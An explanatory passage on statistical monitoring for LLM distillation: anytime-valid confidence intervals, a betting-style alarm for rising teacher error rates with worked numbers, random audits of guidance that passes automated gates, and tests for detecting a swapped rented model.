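The teacher's guidance also needs fresh random checks. Looking at the results repeatedly makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulated audits of several agents, with a new interval after every episode. With ordinary 95% intervals, only 53.5% of simulations finished without any interval missing the true value. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring raised that to 99.5%, but they were wider.

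An alarm can allow for repeated looks in the same way. Suppose the teacher's guidance is normally wrong on at most 2.5% of steps, and the developer wants to know if this rises to 10%. Experts judge the guidance on 20 random steps, each from a different solution, at each of ten checkpoints. The alarm works like a series of bets:

1. The developer starts with an imaginary dollar and divides it into ten stakes of 10 cents, one for each checkpoint.
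2. Each stake comes into play at its own checkpoint and stays in play until the end.
3. Every wrong item multiplies all the stakes in play by 0.10/0.025 = 4, and every right one multiplies them by 0.90/0.975 = 0.923.
4. The alarm sounds if the total reaches $20.

If the error rate never exceeds 2.5%, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The developer can look at the total after every check without raising that chance.

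Five wrong items in one set of 20 turn a new 10-cent stake into about $31 and set off the alarm. Four turn it into about $7, which isn't enough alone. If the error rate rises to 10%, the alarm goes off after about 80 checks, or four checkpoints. If it rises to 30%, one checkpoint is usually enough. The separate stakes matter because a stake typically shrinks to about 1% of its original size after 100 checks at the normal error rate, and would then respond very slowly to a new problem.

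These 200 checks are in addition to the original 1,000. A cheap AI judge can help the developer get a more precise estimate from them, as in prediction-powered inference. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a similar method whose confidence intervals stay valid whenever the developer stops checking.

The checks must include guidance that looks fine. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a system that releases some changes on automatic scores alone and tests the doubtful ones on users. In one simulation where the scores stopped predicting real results, a monitor that used only the user tests detected the failure in just 1.7% of runs. The paper proposes auditing a random share of what the system releases. In distillation, that means checking a random share of the guidance that passes the gate.

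A developer who rents the teacher from another company should also check that it is still the same model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests this with a similar betting method. The method needed about 28 queries on average to detect a different size of model from the same family and about 68 to detect another model altogether. It almost never detected a change in sampling randomness within 200 queries.
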